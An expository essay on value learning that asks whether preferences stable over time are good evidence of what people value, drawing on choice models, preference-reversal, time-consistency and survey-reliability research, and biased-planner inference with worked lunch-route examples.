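# Consistency of preferences over time as a signal in value learning

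## What it means for a preference to stay the same

Value learning is the attempt to infer what people want from their choices, ratings or statements, so that a system can act on it. This is difficult when the evidence conflicts. For example, a person might decide at breakfast to have lunch at a vegetarian café, then pass a doughnut shop on the way and buy a doughnut instead. Software that orders this person's lunches would have to learn from both the plan and the purchase. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) simulated this walk to study the problem in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. They also mention a harder example, someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A system could predict that person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what the person values.

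One proposal is to trust preferences that stay the same. A preference is stable if the person expresses it again when asked, or shows it again under equivalent conditions. Someone who plans to go to the café every morning has a stable preference for it. The hope is that this preference is also robust, meaning that the person would keep it when informed, in different moods and settings, and after reflection. The preference for the doughnut would then count as momentary, held only because of a passing state or cue such as hunger or the smell from the shop. An observer can check stability by asking or observing again, but can't check robustness directly, because it concerns what the person would want in circumstances that may never arise.

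### Choices as evidence of value

People give evidence of their preferences when they pick the better of two chatbot answers, score an answer from 1 to 7, correct a robot's arm in mid-movement, or say what they want. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that most of these can be treated as choices from a set of options, where each option corresponds to something the machine might do. In a comparison, the options are the two answers shown. In a demonstration, they are all the routes the person could have taken. Someone who switches a robot off has chosen "off" over leaving it alone, and a spoken instruction corresponds to the behaviours that would satisfy it.

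The scheme still needs a link between what people value and what they choose. The usual assumption is that people choose noisily, with better options more likely to win. If r(c) is the value, or reward, of option c, then the probability of choosing it is

P(c) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in the set. This is the softmax rule, also known as Boltzmann rationality. Its parameter β measures how closely choice follows value. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the best option wins almost every time. The probability is proportional to the exponential of the value, so only differences in value matter. With β = 1, an option one unit better than its only rival wins 73% of the time, and with β = 3 it wins 95%. Jeon and colleagues derive the rule from a modest picture of human competence: among all patterns of choice that come within a given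 distance of the best reward on average, it is the most random one. A learning system runs the rule backwards. It starts with a prior belief about the person's values and uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of those values that would have made the observed choice likely.

For two options, the rule reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to train reward models, which learn from human judgements to predict how highly people would rate an output. The rule is still a working assumption, and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies it to demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and the off switch.

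The softmax rule implies an explanation for changed answers, though its users seldom state it. If a person chooses A with probability p and each answer is an independent draw, two answers agree with probability p² + (1−p)². That is about 61% for the 73% preference and 91% for the 95% preference. On this account, a changed answer means only that the options were close in value. Some data fit this explanation. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and favoured the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers then tested their models only on the "much better" comparisons, a small example of treating more repeatable answers as more trustworthy.

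The person may buy the doughnut every noon because the shop is near and the café is still a walk away. A softmax learner that gives equal weight to one plan for the café and one doughnut purchase would miss this bias and assign the two options about the same value, as if the person were wavering between them. Evans and colleagues object to the standard assumption that such errors are random noise, because people depart from their own best interests in systematic ways. They instead build the bias into the model of how a person plans. A learner that treated the bias as noise would become more certain of the wrong answer as it saw more choices.

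### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

A preference reversal occurs when someone ranks A over B on one occasion or by one method, and B over A on another. The lunch example looks like a reversal between occasions. Reversals between methods can happen within an hour, when only the form of the question has changed.

The classic demonstration, Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), paired safe bets with bold ones of almost equal average payoff. In one pair, the safe bet, called the P bet, gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The bold one, the $ bet, gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average the first is worth $3.95 and the second $3.94. In the main experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in six such pairs. After about an hour of other work, they imagined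 that they owned each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Of these students, 127 made the expected reversal every time they could, putting a higher price on the $ bet whenever they had chosen the P bet. The opposite reversal was rare, and 144 students never made it.

Indifference does not explain the result. The students rated how strongly they preferred each bet they chose, on a scale of 1 to 4. When they chose the P bet, the average rating was 3.10 if their later prices contradicted the choice and 3.06 if the prices agreed with it. Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people think differently when pricing bets than when choosing between them. On their account, people naming a price start from the amount to win and adjust downward for the bad odds, usually not far enough, but have no such starting point when choosing. A further experiment with 49 pairs supported this.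 The more the $ bet's prize exceeded the P bet's, the more people priced the $ bet higher than the P bet (a correlation of .55 across pairs), but the size of the prize was almost uncorrelated with which bet they chose (−.03). Reversals were less frequent in that experiment, which asked for buying prices. These run lower than selling prices.

For value learning, Lichtenstein and Slovic's interview with one student, who had played for real stakes, matters more than the averages. They had asked him for every choice and every price three times. He chose the safe bet every time and priced it at 400 points each time, but he priced the bold bet at 500, 650 and 550. Each method gave the same ranking all three times, but the two rankings were opposite. Lichtenstein then showed him how this pattern could lose him points. He would pay 550 points for the bold bet, swap it for the safe one, and sell that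 for 401, losing 149 points in a cycle that could be repeated. He conceded the logic and said he might change something, but still would not say that he would be happier playing the bold bet. A system that recorded only his choices or only his prices would have had stable evidence for a ranking, but which ranking would have depended on the method.

Judgements of chatbot answers show a similar gap. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected scores from 1 to 7 for individual answers and, separately, choices between pairs of the same answers. Rankings derived from the scores disagreed with the choices in 58% of the human comparisons. That figure overstates outright reversals because it includes cases where the scores tied but the choice had a winner. The method of asking also affected which system looked better. When people compared answers directly, selecting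 outputs with a reward model trained on comparisons gave a lead of 11.2 points over the unaided model, while selecting with one trained on scores gave a lead of 5.3. When people scored the answers instead, the leads were 4 and 5 points respectively.

### The same payments on different dates

Reversals over time need finer vocabulary, because "the same preference later" can mean several things. Economists have worked this out for dated payments, and one set of questions is enough to define the terms. Suppose an experimenter asks one person three questions:

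- Near, asked on 1 March: $100 today or $110 tomorrow?
- Far, asked on 1 March: $100 on 31 March or $110 on 1 April?
- Return, asked on 31 March: $100 today or $110 tomorrow?

Preferences are stationary if, on a given decision date, postponing two delayed options equally doesn't change how they are ranked. Here, that means giving the same answer to Near and Far. Preferences are time invariant if options at fixed delays from now are ranked the same way on every decision date, so the answers to Near and Return must match. Preferences are time consistent if two dated options are ranked the same way whenever the choice is made, so the answers to Far and Return must match, since both concern the same payments but are asked on different days.

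Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, proved that any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. Suppose a person satisfies stationarity and time invariance and, on 1 March, prefers $110 on 1 April to $100 on 31 March. By stationarity, this person also prefers, on 1 March, $110 tomorrow to $100 today. By time invariance, they still prefer $110 tomorrow to $100 today on 31 March. "Today" and "tomorrow" are then 31 March and 1 April, so they rank the two original payments as they did on 1 March, which is time consistency. The other two cases work the same way. It follows that anyone who violates one of the properties violates at least two.

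| Near | Far | Return | What holds | A possible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $110 | $110 | $110 | All three | Steady patience |
| $100 | $110 | $100 | Time invariance only | Money on the spot has a special pull |
| $110 | $110 | $100 | Stationarity only | The person is short of cash at the end of March |
| $100 | $110 | $110 | Time consistency only | The person doubted the payer on 1 March, and the payer has since come back |

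The reasons in the last two rows follow Halevy's suggestions, and neither involves weakness of will. Distinguishing the rows matters in practice because about half of the time-inconsistent people in Halevy's experiment gave stationary answers, so questions asked on a single day would not have identified them.

The pattern in the second row is the famous one, and its usual explanation rests on the shape of the discount function, the weight given to a reward as a function of its delay. In the standard economic model the weight at delay t is exponential:

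D(t) = 1/(1+ρ)^t

with a constant discount rate ρ per period. Every extra day divides the value by the same amount. The choice between $100 and $110 a day later then depends only on whether ρ is above or below 10% a day, and it makes no difference whether the pair is due now or in a month. The hyperbolic alternative is

D(t) = 1/(1+kt)

where k sets how steeply value falls. Put k at 0.2 per day. On 1 March, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 110/1.2, or about 92, so the person takes the $100. The same pair postponed by 30 days is worth 100/7, about 14.3, against 110/7.2, about 15.3, so the person plans to wait for the $110. When 31 March comes the values are 100 and 92 again, and the plan collapses. One extra day matters a great deal when the alternative is now, and very little at the end of a month's wait. The lunch has the same structure, with the café ahead at breakfast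 and the doughnut ahead at the shop door.

The example is clear but not very realistic, because it needs a k above 0.1 per day. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) reports an early survey by the economist Richard Thaler in which the median respondent wanted $20 in a month to give up $15 now. That implies a k of about 0.011 per day, and a person with that k would wait a day for an extra $10. Thaler's respondents did show the declining impatience that the hyperbola describes, with implied yearly rates of 345% over a month, 120% over a year and 19% over ten years. But Daniel Read's finding that people discount more in total when a period is divided into parts may also explain this decline. He found that the rate for a 24-month interval was lower than the compounded rate for its three eight-month parts, while the three parts had roughly equal rates.

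Experimenters have also usually inferred broken plans rather than observed them. Frederick and colleagues note that the studies they cite for the $100/$110 type of reversal asked both the Near and Far questions at one sitting. Readers then assumed that a person brought back a month later would give the Near answer again. That assumption is time invariance, and a mismatch between Near and Far amounts to a broken plan only if it holds. Inconsistent terminology makes this assumption easy to miss. Frederick and colleagues write "stationary discounting" for what Halevy calls time invariance, and Millner and Heal (2018) show that several economists use "time consistency" to mean stationarity and time invariance together, which is a stronger condition.

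Some apparent reversals disappear once the options are described properly. The essay *Time consistency and stationarity* gives the case of a person who likes an occasional glass of wine but not two days running. This person had none yesterday and wants a glass today. A bottle is already due to be opened in nine days, so the person prefers no wine on the tenth day. These preferences violate stationarity, and when the tenth day arrives they will seem to violate time invariance too. Yet the person never disagrees with an earlier self about what to drink on any given day. The preferences only seem to reverse because "wine today" is treated as the same option whatever the person drank the day before. Halevy states that the 2015 definitions place no such restriction on preferences. The essay disputes this, on the ground that ranking single dated items only makes sense if the surrounding days do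 not matter. The essay's point is the safer one to build on for a learner that works from purchase logs, since a log with wine on Monday and water on Tuesday may record one settled preference for variety.

### Asking again, and asking in other words

Asking a person again can mean two things. A system can repeat the question "$100 today or $110 tomorrow?", or it can ask again about the same payments, those due on 31 March and 1 April. The hyperbolic discounter answers the repeated question consistently, taking the $100 every day. Only asking again about the same payments reveals the conflict. Similarly, someone who plans on the café every morning and buys a doughnut every noon has two stable preferences, and repetition alone gives no reason to favour the morning preference.

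Psychologists and survey researchers use a measure called test-retest reliability, which is how closely people's answers agree when they are asked the same question twice. It resembles time invariance because only the date changes. But time invariance is a property of a person's preferences, and its definition assumes that answers contain no error. Test-retest reliability is measured from actual answers, so inattention, guessing and real changes of mind all lower it. High reliability also doesn't show that people would give the same answer if asked in a different way. The student with the two bets would have scored high both on choices and on rankings by price.

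*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) lists four checks for human feedback on language models. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a language model towards the answers that a reward model scores highly.) Temporal consistency, or test-retest consistency, means that the same annotator, a person paid to judge outputs, rates the same item alike at different times. Framing consistency means that two wordings with the same meaning get the same response. People often fail this check, as when they treat a 90% survival rate more favourably than a 10% death rate. Order consistency means that the response doesn't depend on the order of the options, and cross-item consistency means that an annotator takes the same side across different questions about one underlying value. An annotator can pass any of these checks and fail the rest. For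 example, someone who always prefers the answer on the left will be perfectly consistent from week to week if the layout stays the same, but will fail the order check.

Each check depends on a judgement that two conditions are equivalent, and the example of the wine drinker shows how easily that judgement goes wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues point to another limit. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each may answer consistently, and repeating the question will not reveal that they are judging by different criteria.

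Their case for the checks is still reasonable within its limits. They argue that a genuine preference should show up consistently under equivalent conditions, so an inconsistent answer is evidence that the annotator had no settled preference to report. The proposal to trust stable preferences depends on the reverse inference, that a consistent preference is worth acting on. But a preference can be genuine without being robust enough to act on, as when a smoker wants the next cigarette.

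A repeated answer is stronger evidence of a robust preference when answers seldom repeat for other reasons. Suppose robust preferences repeat 95% of the time. If all other answers were guesses that repeated 50% of the time, a repeated answer would nearly double the odds that the preference was robust. If they instead came from habit, recurring temptation or a fixed layout, and repeated 90% of the time, a repeated answer would raise the odds by about 6%. Researchers could estimate the repeat rate for these other answers if they knew which preferences were robust, but that is what they are trying to find out. They can observe stability but not robustness, so they need a justification for inferring one from the other.

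## The view that stable answers show the real preference

The most direct justification is that temporary influences on a person's answers should cancel out over time, leaving the effect of lasting ones. Moods, distractions and the order of the options change from one occasion to the next, so they push the answers in different directions. A lasting preference pushes them the same way every time. On this view, whatever recurs in the answers comes mainly from the preference, and an answer that doesn't recur may have no preference behind it. Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about whether voters who change their answers have opinions at all.

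### Voters who changed sides

In 1964 the American political scientist Philip Converse reported on a study in which interviewers asked the same voters the same policy questions three times, about two years apart. On a typical question, about 13 in 20 voters took the same side in two consecutive interviews, compared with 10 in 20 expected by chance. Converse estimated from congressional votes that 18 in 20 members of Congress would have kept their positions. Voters' first answers were as good a predictor of their third answers as their second answers were. If voters had been changing their minds gradually, the second answers should have been the better predictor.

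Converse concluded that some voters had fixed opinions and the rest answered at random. This model almost perfectly fitted the answers to one question, whether government or private business should handle things like housing and electric power. Converse estimated that fewer than 20% of voters had a real opinion on it and that the rest gave non-attitudes, which are answers from people who hold no view. The model fitted his other questions less well, which he put down to a small number of people who had really changed their minds.

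*Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (Achen, 1975) attributes the inconsistency to the survey questions instead. Achen's model allows for vagueness in the wording and the answer options. When he estimated this vagueness and applied the estimates to the main earlier study, it explained nearly all the inconsistency. On this account, most voters had opinions, but the survey recorded them badly.

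The two accounts are hard to separate with only two or three interviews. Suppose opinion on a yes-or-no question is evenly divided, and that 30% of people have fixed opinions while 70% answer at random. Then 65% will give the same answer twice, which is Converse's 13 in 20. Now suppose instead that everyone has an opinion but gives the answer that matches it only about 77% of the time. Again, 65% will give the same answer twice. Both accounts also predict that 47.5% will give the same answer in all three of three interviews. After ten interviews the predictions differ, with about 30% of people never changing their answer on the first account and about 8% on the second.

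Converse had separate evidence for his side. People who had raised an issue unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave far more stable answers on it, almost as stable as party loyalty. If bad wording were the whole problem, it should have made their answers unstable too. This is a good argument, though people who care about an issue may also be better at working out what a vague question means.

### Separating what lasts from error

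The model behind replies like Achen's treats each answer as a score on a scale:

answer = lasting component + error

reliability = variance of the lasting component / total variance

If lasting views have a variance of 4 across people, and error adds another 4, the reliability is 0.5. Suppose also that each person's lasting view stays the same, and that errors are unrelated between rounds and have the same variance each time. Then the correlation between any two rounds of answers equals the reliability, however far apart the rounds are. Converse found this pattern, and it can arise even if nobody answers purely at random. By contrast, if there were no error and each answer depended only on the one before, a correlation of 0.4 between neighbouring rounds would shrink to 0.16 between the first and third.

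Reliability describes a question asked of a particular group, so it can mislead about individuals. In a like-minded group whose lasting views have a variance of only 1, the same question with the same errors has a reliability of 0.2, even though the members may be just as sure of their opinions. If everyone held the same firm view, the reliability would be zero.

The model also suggests a remedy, which is to ask several questions about the same issue and average the answers. The lasting component appears in every answer, while independent errors partly cancel. If one question has reliability ρ, the average of k similar questions has reliability

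kρ / (1 + (k−1)ρ)

so ten questions with a reliability of 0.4 each give an average with a reliability of 0.87. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder took this route in *The Strength of Issues* (2008), which uses multiple survey items to measure how stable people's issue preferences are. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, count it among the demonstrations that ordinary citizens have genuine preferences on a wide range of topics.

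The best support for this view is that averaging can recover a steady opinion from answers that look erratic one at a time. But averaging also preserves any other influence that persists across answers, such as a habit of agreeing with whatever the interviewer reads out, a consistent misreading of the question, or an arbitrary anchor that shaped the first answer and every later one.

Calling the changes "error" also doesn't explain what causes them. Zaller and Feldman (1992), quoted by Jenke and King, complained that the term was little more than another name for unexplained variance. Jenke and King looked for the cause. In 53 surveys, most of which asked people to choose between two candidates with randomly assigned attributes, an average of 23% changed their answer when asked the same question again. Rewriting four questions from a 2008 national election survey to meet current standards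 made no significant difference. In other experiments, Jenke and King told people, for example, that Candidate A had a three in four chance of being better for them and the country, and that nothing else was known about the candidates. The best policy is to vote for A every time, but in eight such experiments about half the participants did not consistently choose the option with the better odds.

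Jenke and King conclude that much of the change in answers is randomness intrinsic to human beings, and that neither missing opinions nor bad questions are the main cause. Their results are more compatible with Achen's emphasis on flawed questions than that conclusion suggests. Almost nobody changed their answer when asked their gender, while 53% did on a long question about environmental regulation with a seven-point scale. Part of that difference is unsurprising, since gender is hardly a matter of opinion and seven options offer more ways to change. Still, Jenke and King advise researchers to write simpler questions.

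The voting experiments matter more for value learning. Some people seem to match their choices to the odds, which is called probability matching. A voter who thinks the odds are 3 to 1 that A is the better choice, and so votes for A three times in four, will repeat a vote only 62.5% of the time, even though that belief is clear and never changes. So a changed answer is weak evidence that someone has no preference.

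### What a retest is worth

A repeated answer is weak evidence too, at least when there is only one. Compare someone who picks A 90% of the time with someone who picks A 60% of the time, and suppose that each answer is independent of the last. Their chances of repeating an answer are:

- 90% chooser: 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82
- 60% chooser: 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52

The 90% chooser repeats an answer with probability 0.82 and the 60% chooser with probability 0.52, so a repeat favours the 90% chooser by only about 1.6 to 1. A changed answer is somewhat more informative, favouring the 60% chooser by about 2.7 to 1 (0.48 to 0.18).

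Longer runs distinguish the two choosers much better. The 90% chooser gives ten identical answers with probability 0.349, and the 60% chooser with probability 0.006, so such a run favours the first by about 58 to 1. Even if 60% choosers are ten times as common, the odds after the run are nearly 6 to 1 in favour of the 90% chooser. Requiring a perfect run would needlessly exclude about two thirds of 90% choosers, though, because nine As and one B still favour the 90% chooser by almost 10 to 1.

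These figures depend on the answers being independent. If the 60% chooser remembers the first answer and copies it half the time, the chance of a repeat rises from 0.52 to 0.76, and a retest hardly distinguishes the two people. Waiting longer between questions reduces this problem but gives circumstances more time to change.

### Stable or merely strong

Even an unlimited number of independent retests would leave a deeper difficulty. For two options, the softmax rule can be written as

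log(p / (1−p)) = β × (value of A − value of B)

where p is the probability of choosing A. The left side is 2.2 for the 90% chooser and 0.4 for the 60% chooser. Retests can pin down this number, but it is a product. The 90% chooser may see a wide gap in value and answer carelessly, or see a narrow gap and answer with great care. What stability measures is the gap in value relative to the noise, which is one meaning of a strong preference.

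A preference can be strong without being robust, or robust without being strong. A smoker who wants to quit will still choose a cigarette almost every time. Someone else may like tea slightly better than coffee, choose it 60% of the time, and keep that slight preference however much they learn or think about it. A rule that trusts only stable choices would accept the smoker's preference for cigarettes and reject the other person's preference for tea.

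Throwing out changed answers can also distort what a learner infers. Suppose a system asks every question twice and keeps only the answers that match. If a person chooses A 60% of the time, 69% of their matching pairs (0.36/0.52) will be for A. The filter doubles the log odds, so a learner that treated each matching pair as a single ordinary answer would estimate every gap in value at twice its true size. It would still rank the options correctly, but it would overstate these gaps relative to any measured without the filter.

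Discarding changed answers makes more sense when a learner pools answers from many people, some of whom have no view. Converse's respondents who answer as if tossing a coin would move the pooled estimate towards indifference, and the filter removes more of their answers than of anyone else's. But it is difficult to do this without also discarding weak preferences, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that an annotator who picks A 75% of the time has a weak preference.

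### People the default does not move

Economists have a version of this idea for choices that depend on how the options are presented. In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2018) assume that people who choose the same way under every frame are choosing what they prefer, which they call the consistency principle. A frame is any feature of the situation that affects the choice without affecting what the person prefers, such as which option is the default. The date of the decision can also be a frame, but someone who orders hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer is not being inconsistent, because the season changes which is better.

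Their method can work even if each person chooses only once. Suppose 40% of an internet company's customers share their data when they have to opt in, and 65% do when they have to opt out. If no one rejects an option because it is the default, and the two groups of customers are otherwise alike, then 40% would share under either policy, 35% would refuse under either, and 25% would follow the default. Among the consistent customers, 40 out of 75, or 53%, prefer to share.

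Goldin and Reck applied this to a large American health care and insurance firm that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically in 1998. Enrolment was 49.1% when employees had to opt in and 85.9% when they had to opt out. So 63.2% of employees were unaffected by the default, and 77.7% of these preferred to enrol.

To say anything precise about the other 36.8%, one has to assume something about why they followed the default. The simplest assumption, which Goldin and Reck call consistency independence, is that being swayed by the default has nothing to do with what a person prefers. The consistent employees can then speak for everybody. But the data suggest otherwise, since groups of employees with more consistent members also had a larger share who preferred to enrol. The estimates depend on what replaces the assumption:

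| Assumption about employees who followed the default | Share of them preferring to enrol | Share of all employees preferring to enrol |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 49.1–85.9% |
| Same preferences as consistent employees | 77.7% | 77.7% |
| Same preferences as consistent employees of the same pay, age, sex and race | 70.9% | 75.0% |
| They followed the default because less was at stake for them | 56.1% | 69.2% |

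The last row again concerns strength of preference. If people reject a default only when they care enough, the consistent ones are those with the strongest preferences, and they may want different things from everyone else. Goldin and Reck suggest looking for a change that makes people more consistent without altering what they want, such as an easier form or less time pressure. In their privacy example, if such a change raises the percentage of customers who are consistent from 75% to 95%, and the percentage who consistently agree to share their data from 40% to 45%, then 25% of the newly consistent customers (5 of 20 percentage points) prefer to share, compared with 53% of those who were already consistent. A learner that used the already consistent customers to predict what the newly consistent ones want would have overestimated the percentage who prefer to share by about 28 points.

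One could instead hold, with Converse, that people whose answers change with the framing have no preference worth recovering. Goldin and Reck note that the analysis could then stop at the consistent group. But the consistency principle can fail even for that group. An employee who refuses the pension whether or not enrollment is the default may do so only because they give too much weight to money now, and a bias that acts equally in every frame can't be distinguished from a preference by checking for consistency.

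### Muddle and spread

Proposals for very powerful AI systems also give less weight to unsettled wishes. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that such a system should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. People's present choices don't show this directly, so the system would have to infer it, which he calls extrapolation. He introduced two measures, which he described as ad hoc, of how unsettled the result might be.

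Spread is unpredictability in what a person would want. If the system can predict no better than a 30% chance that someone will want a banana tomorrow, that wish has spread. Muddle is self-contradiction. A person who wouldn't want the banana after getting it, but would complain indignantly if it never came, has a muddled wish. Spread and muddle both reduce a wish's influence on what the system does. A minor, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might have less influence than a strong, unmuddled one held by 10%.

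This supports the view that unsettled wishes deserve less weight, but retests are a poor way to measure muddle or spread. The muddled person asks for the banana every time there isn't one, and so gives the same answer at every retest under equivalent conditions. Spread concerns what people would want after extrapolation, which can be more settled than what they say now. Yudkowsky imagines someone who can't decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City, but who would predictably move to Australia if they were a nicer person. Their answers today would change from week to week, although their extrapolated wish has little spread.

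Yudkowsky also treats strength as separate from these measures. Agreement carries more weight when people back their wishes with stronger emotions or a more settled philosophy. As wishes become less settled, wishes for something to happen lose influence faster than wishes for it not to happen. Suppose there is an 80% chance that humanity's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. Yudkowsky thinks that might be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes.

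## The view that a fixed preference lies beneath a predictable bias

One view is that a person has a lasting preference and also a bias that distorts their choices in predictable ways. A learner that models the bias can infer the preference even from behaviour that contradicts it. For example, if someone sets off for a vegetarian café but ends up with a doughnut, an observer can infer that they valued the café enough to set off for it and found the doughnut hard to walk past. Giving less weight to conflicting choices makes sense if the conflicts are random, but a learner can use conflicts that follow a pattern.

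### Two ways to walk to lunch

Evans and colleagues developed this idea with two simulated diners, Alice and Beth. Their map has a café and two branches of a doughnut chain, one close to the starting point and the other beside the shortest path to the café. Alice takes the shortest path towards the café but turns off at the second branch and eats there. Her route is odd whichever food she prefers, because the first branch was nearer if she wanted a doughnut, and she never reached the café. Beth reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the second branch.

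Both diners value an action a in a situation s by the same equation:

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d+1)]

U is the action's immediate utility, k is the strength of discounting, and d is the delay in steps from the moment of decision. The first term is U discounted for this delay. The second is the expected value of everything that follows, where s′ is the next situation, a′ is the next action, and the delay is one step longer. The diners then choose by the softmax rule, with a noise parameter α in place of β.

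Alice and Beth differ in how they predict their later choice, a′. Alice, a naive planner, assumes that her later self will weigh the options as she does now, from a distance, so she predicts a′ using the delay d+1. Beth, a sophisticated planner, knows that each later self will treat its own moment as the present, so she predicts a′ using a delay of 0. When the moment comes, both choose with a delay of 0, so only Beth's prediction is correct. Influential work by the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin drew attention to this distinction.

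A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the two routes arise. Suppose there is no noise and k is 1. A doughnut is worth 10 and lunch at the café is worth 25, and the whole benefit comes on arrival. The first branch is 3 steps from the start and the second is 4. The café is 6 steps from the start by the direct route, which passes the second branch, and 8 by the long one.

At the start, the nearest doughnut is worth 10/4 = 2.5 to Alice and the café 25/7, or about 3.6, so she sets off for the café. At the door of the second branch, the doughnut is worth 10 and the café, still two steps away, is worth 25/3, or about 8.3, so she goes in. Beth foresees that she would do the same and rules out the direct route. She takes the long route, which is worth 25/9, or about 2.8, still more than the 2.5 for the nearest doughnut.

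What each does depends on how much the café is worth:

| Value of the café (doughnut = 10, k = 1) | Naive planner | Sophisticated planner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 17.5 | Eats at the first branch | Eats at the first branch |
| 17.5 to 22.5 | Sets off for the café, eats at the second branch | Eats at the first branch |
| 22.5 to 30 | Sets off for the café, eats at the second branch | Takes the long route to the café |
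| Over 30 | Walks directly to the café | Walks directly to the café |

In the top row, both planners get more from the café in total, yet they go straight to the nearest doughnut every day. Their behaviour on this map is perfectly stable and shows no sign of the bias, so a rule that trusts stable choices would miss it.

### Running the planner backwards

To infer preferences, Evans and colleagues treat everything about the diner as unknown: the utilities, the discount strength k, the noise α, the beliefs about which restaurants are open, and whether the diner discounts at all and, if so, is naive or sophisticated. They start with uniform priors and use Bayes' rule:

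P(diner | actions) ∝ P(actions | diner) × P(diner)

A program then calculates how likely each diner in a grid of possible diners would have been to take the observed walk. From Alice's walk, it infers that she is either very noisy or naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnut, because she headed for it, but not by enough to resist the doughnut.

In the simplified version, that puts the café's utility between 17.5 and 30 if k is 1, between 16 and 20 if k is 0.5, and between about 18.6 and 50 if k is 2. One walk therefore constrains the utilities and the discounting together but leaves each uncertain. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) examines this problem in general.

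False beliefs add to the ambiguity. Suppose there is also a noodle shop on Beth's route, and it is closed. Beth may have been avoiding temptation, or she may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed. The program keeps both explanations. The walk suggests that she likes noodles a lot if she was confident that the shop was open, but it is no evidence about whether she likes them if she knew it was closed.

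The best-known example uses three lunches by one diner on different maps. The diner eats at the doughnut chain twice and at the café once, taking Beth's long route. A learner that counts choices would infer that the diner prefers doughnuts. A model without time inconsistency also infers this and treats the café lunch as noise. But the full model gives a probability of 0.59 that the diner prefers the café. The long route is hard to explain if the diner prefers doughnuts, whereas a sophisticated diner who prefers the café may well eat doughnuts when there is no good way to avoid the shop.

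A probability of 0.59 is only about 1.4 to 1 in favour of the café. The conclusion is this weak because noise remains a possible explanation, and the probability rises if one assumes from the start that high noise is less likely. Watching the same walk again would help rule out noise, since a very noisy diner would be unlikely to repeat it, but would otherwise add little. If Alice is naive with a k of 1, a hundred identical walks are still consistent with any value for the café between 17.5 and 30. But if she stands at a doughnut shop one day with the café a single step away, and walks on, the café must be worth more than 20. On this view, once noise is ruled out, a second observation under different conditions is more useful than a retest under the same ones.

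### Agreement with human observers

Evans and colleagues tested the model by asking people to interpret the same walks. In the first experiment, 120 people saw two earlier lunches that suggested a preference for the café, then either Alice's walk or Beth's. They rated four explanations from 1 to 3. They gave the highest ratings to the explanations that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it, ahead of others such as a wish for variety.

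The second experiment left out the earlier lunches and did not tell participants whether the diner knew which restaurants were open. People wrote their own explanations, 31 for Alice's walk and 40 for Beth's. Temptation was a less popular explanation this time, and people more often suggested a false belief, such as not knowing about the nearer branch, or an ordinary preference, such as liking the second branch better. The model also ranked temptation lower, because only a narrow range of utilities produces either walk. The model's three leading types of explanation matched people's, but this was an easy test, because there were only four types and one was "other".

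In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three lunches and 54% concluded that the diner preferred the café. This is close to the model's 0.59 but supports the model only weakly. Evans and colleagues report a 95% margin of 7 points, but if each person gave a single answer, 7 points is the standard error for a sample of 50 and the margin is about 14. The 54% is also a share of people, whereas the 0.59 is a degree of confidence. If all 50 people had been 59% confident in the café and had named the more likely option, all of them would have chosen the café.

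The experiments show that people explain such behaviour by temptation and false belief, and that the model captures some of this reasoning. This gives the model some support, since people have a lot of practice at working out what others want. But Alice and Beth are fictional, so there were no true preferences to check the answers against, and people and the model could make the same mistake. For example, an observer who thinks of doughnuts as a temptation may wrongly conclude that a doughnut lover really prefers vegetables. Evans and colleagues called their paper a first step, and one of their two priorities for further work was to find a better standard than human judgement.

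### When biased behaviour reveals more

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that bias can make people's preferences easier to infer if the learner knows what the bias is. They simulated eight departures from perfect planning, including short-sightedness, hyperbolic discounting and excessive optimism, in small artificial worlds where they knew the true rewards. For seven of the eight, at least one strength of the bias led to better estimates of those rewards than rational behaviour did.

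Rational people with different values often do the same thing. In a simulated driving task, the learner had to work out which of four sets of values a driver held. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever their values, so the learner gained almost no information (0.004 on a scale where full knowledge would be about 1.39). Among drivers who planned only three steps ahead, those who cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake the car in front. The learner then gained 0.696, about as much as from narrowing four possibilities to two.

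The lunch example shows the same thing. A patient diner with a k of 0 walks directly to the café whether it is worth 11 or 100, so the observer learns only that it is worth more than 10. If the observer knows that Beth's k is 1, her long route shows that the café is worth between 22.5 and 30.

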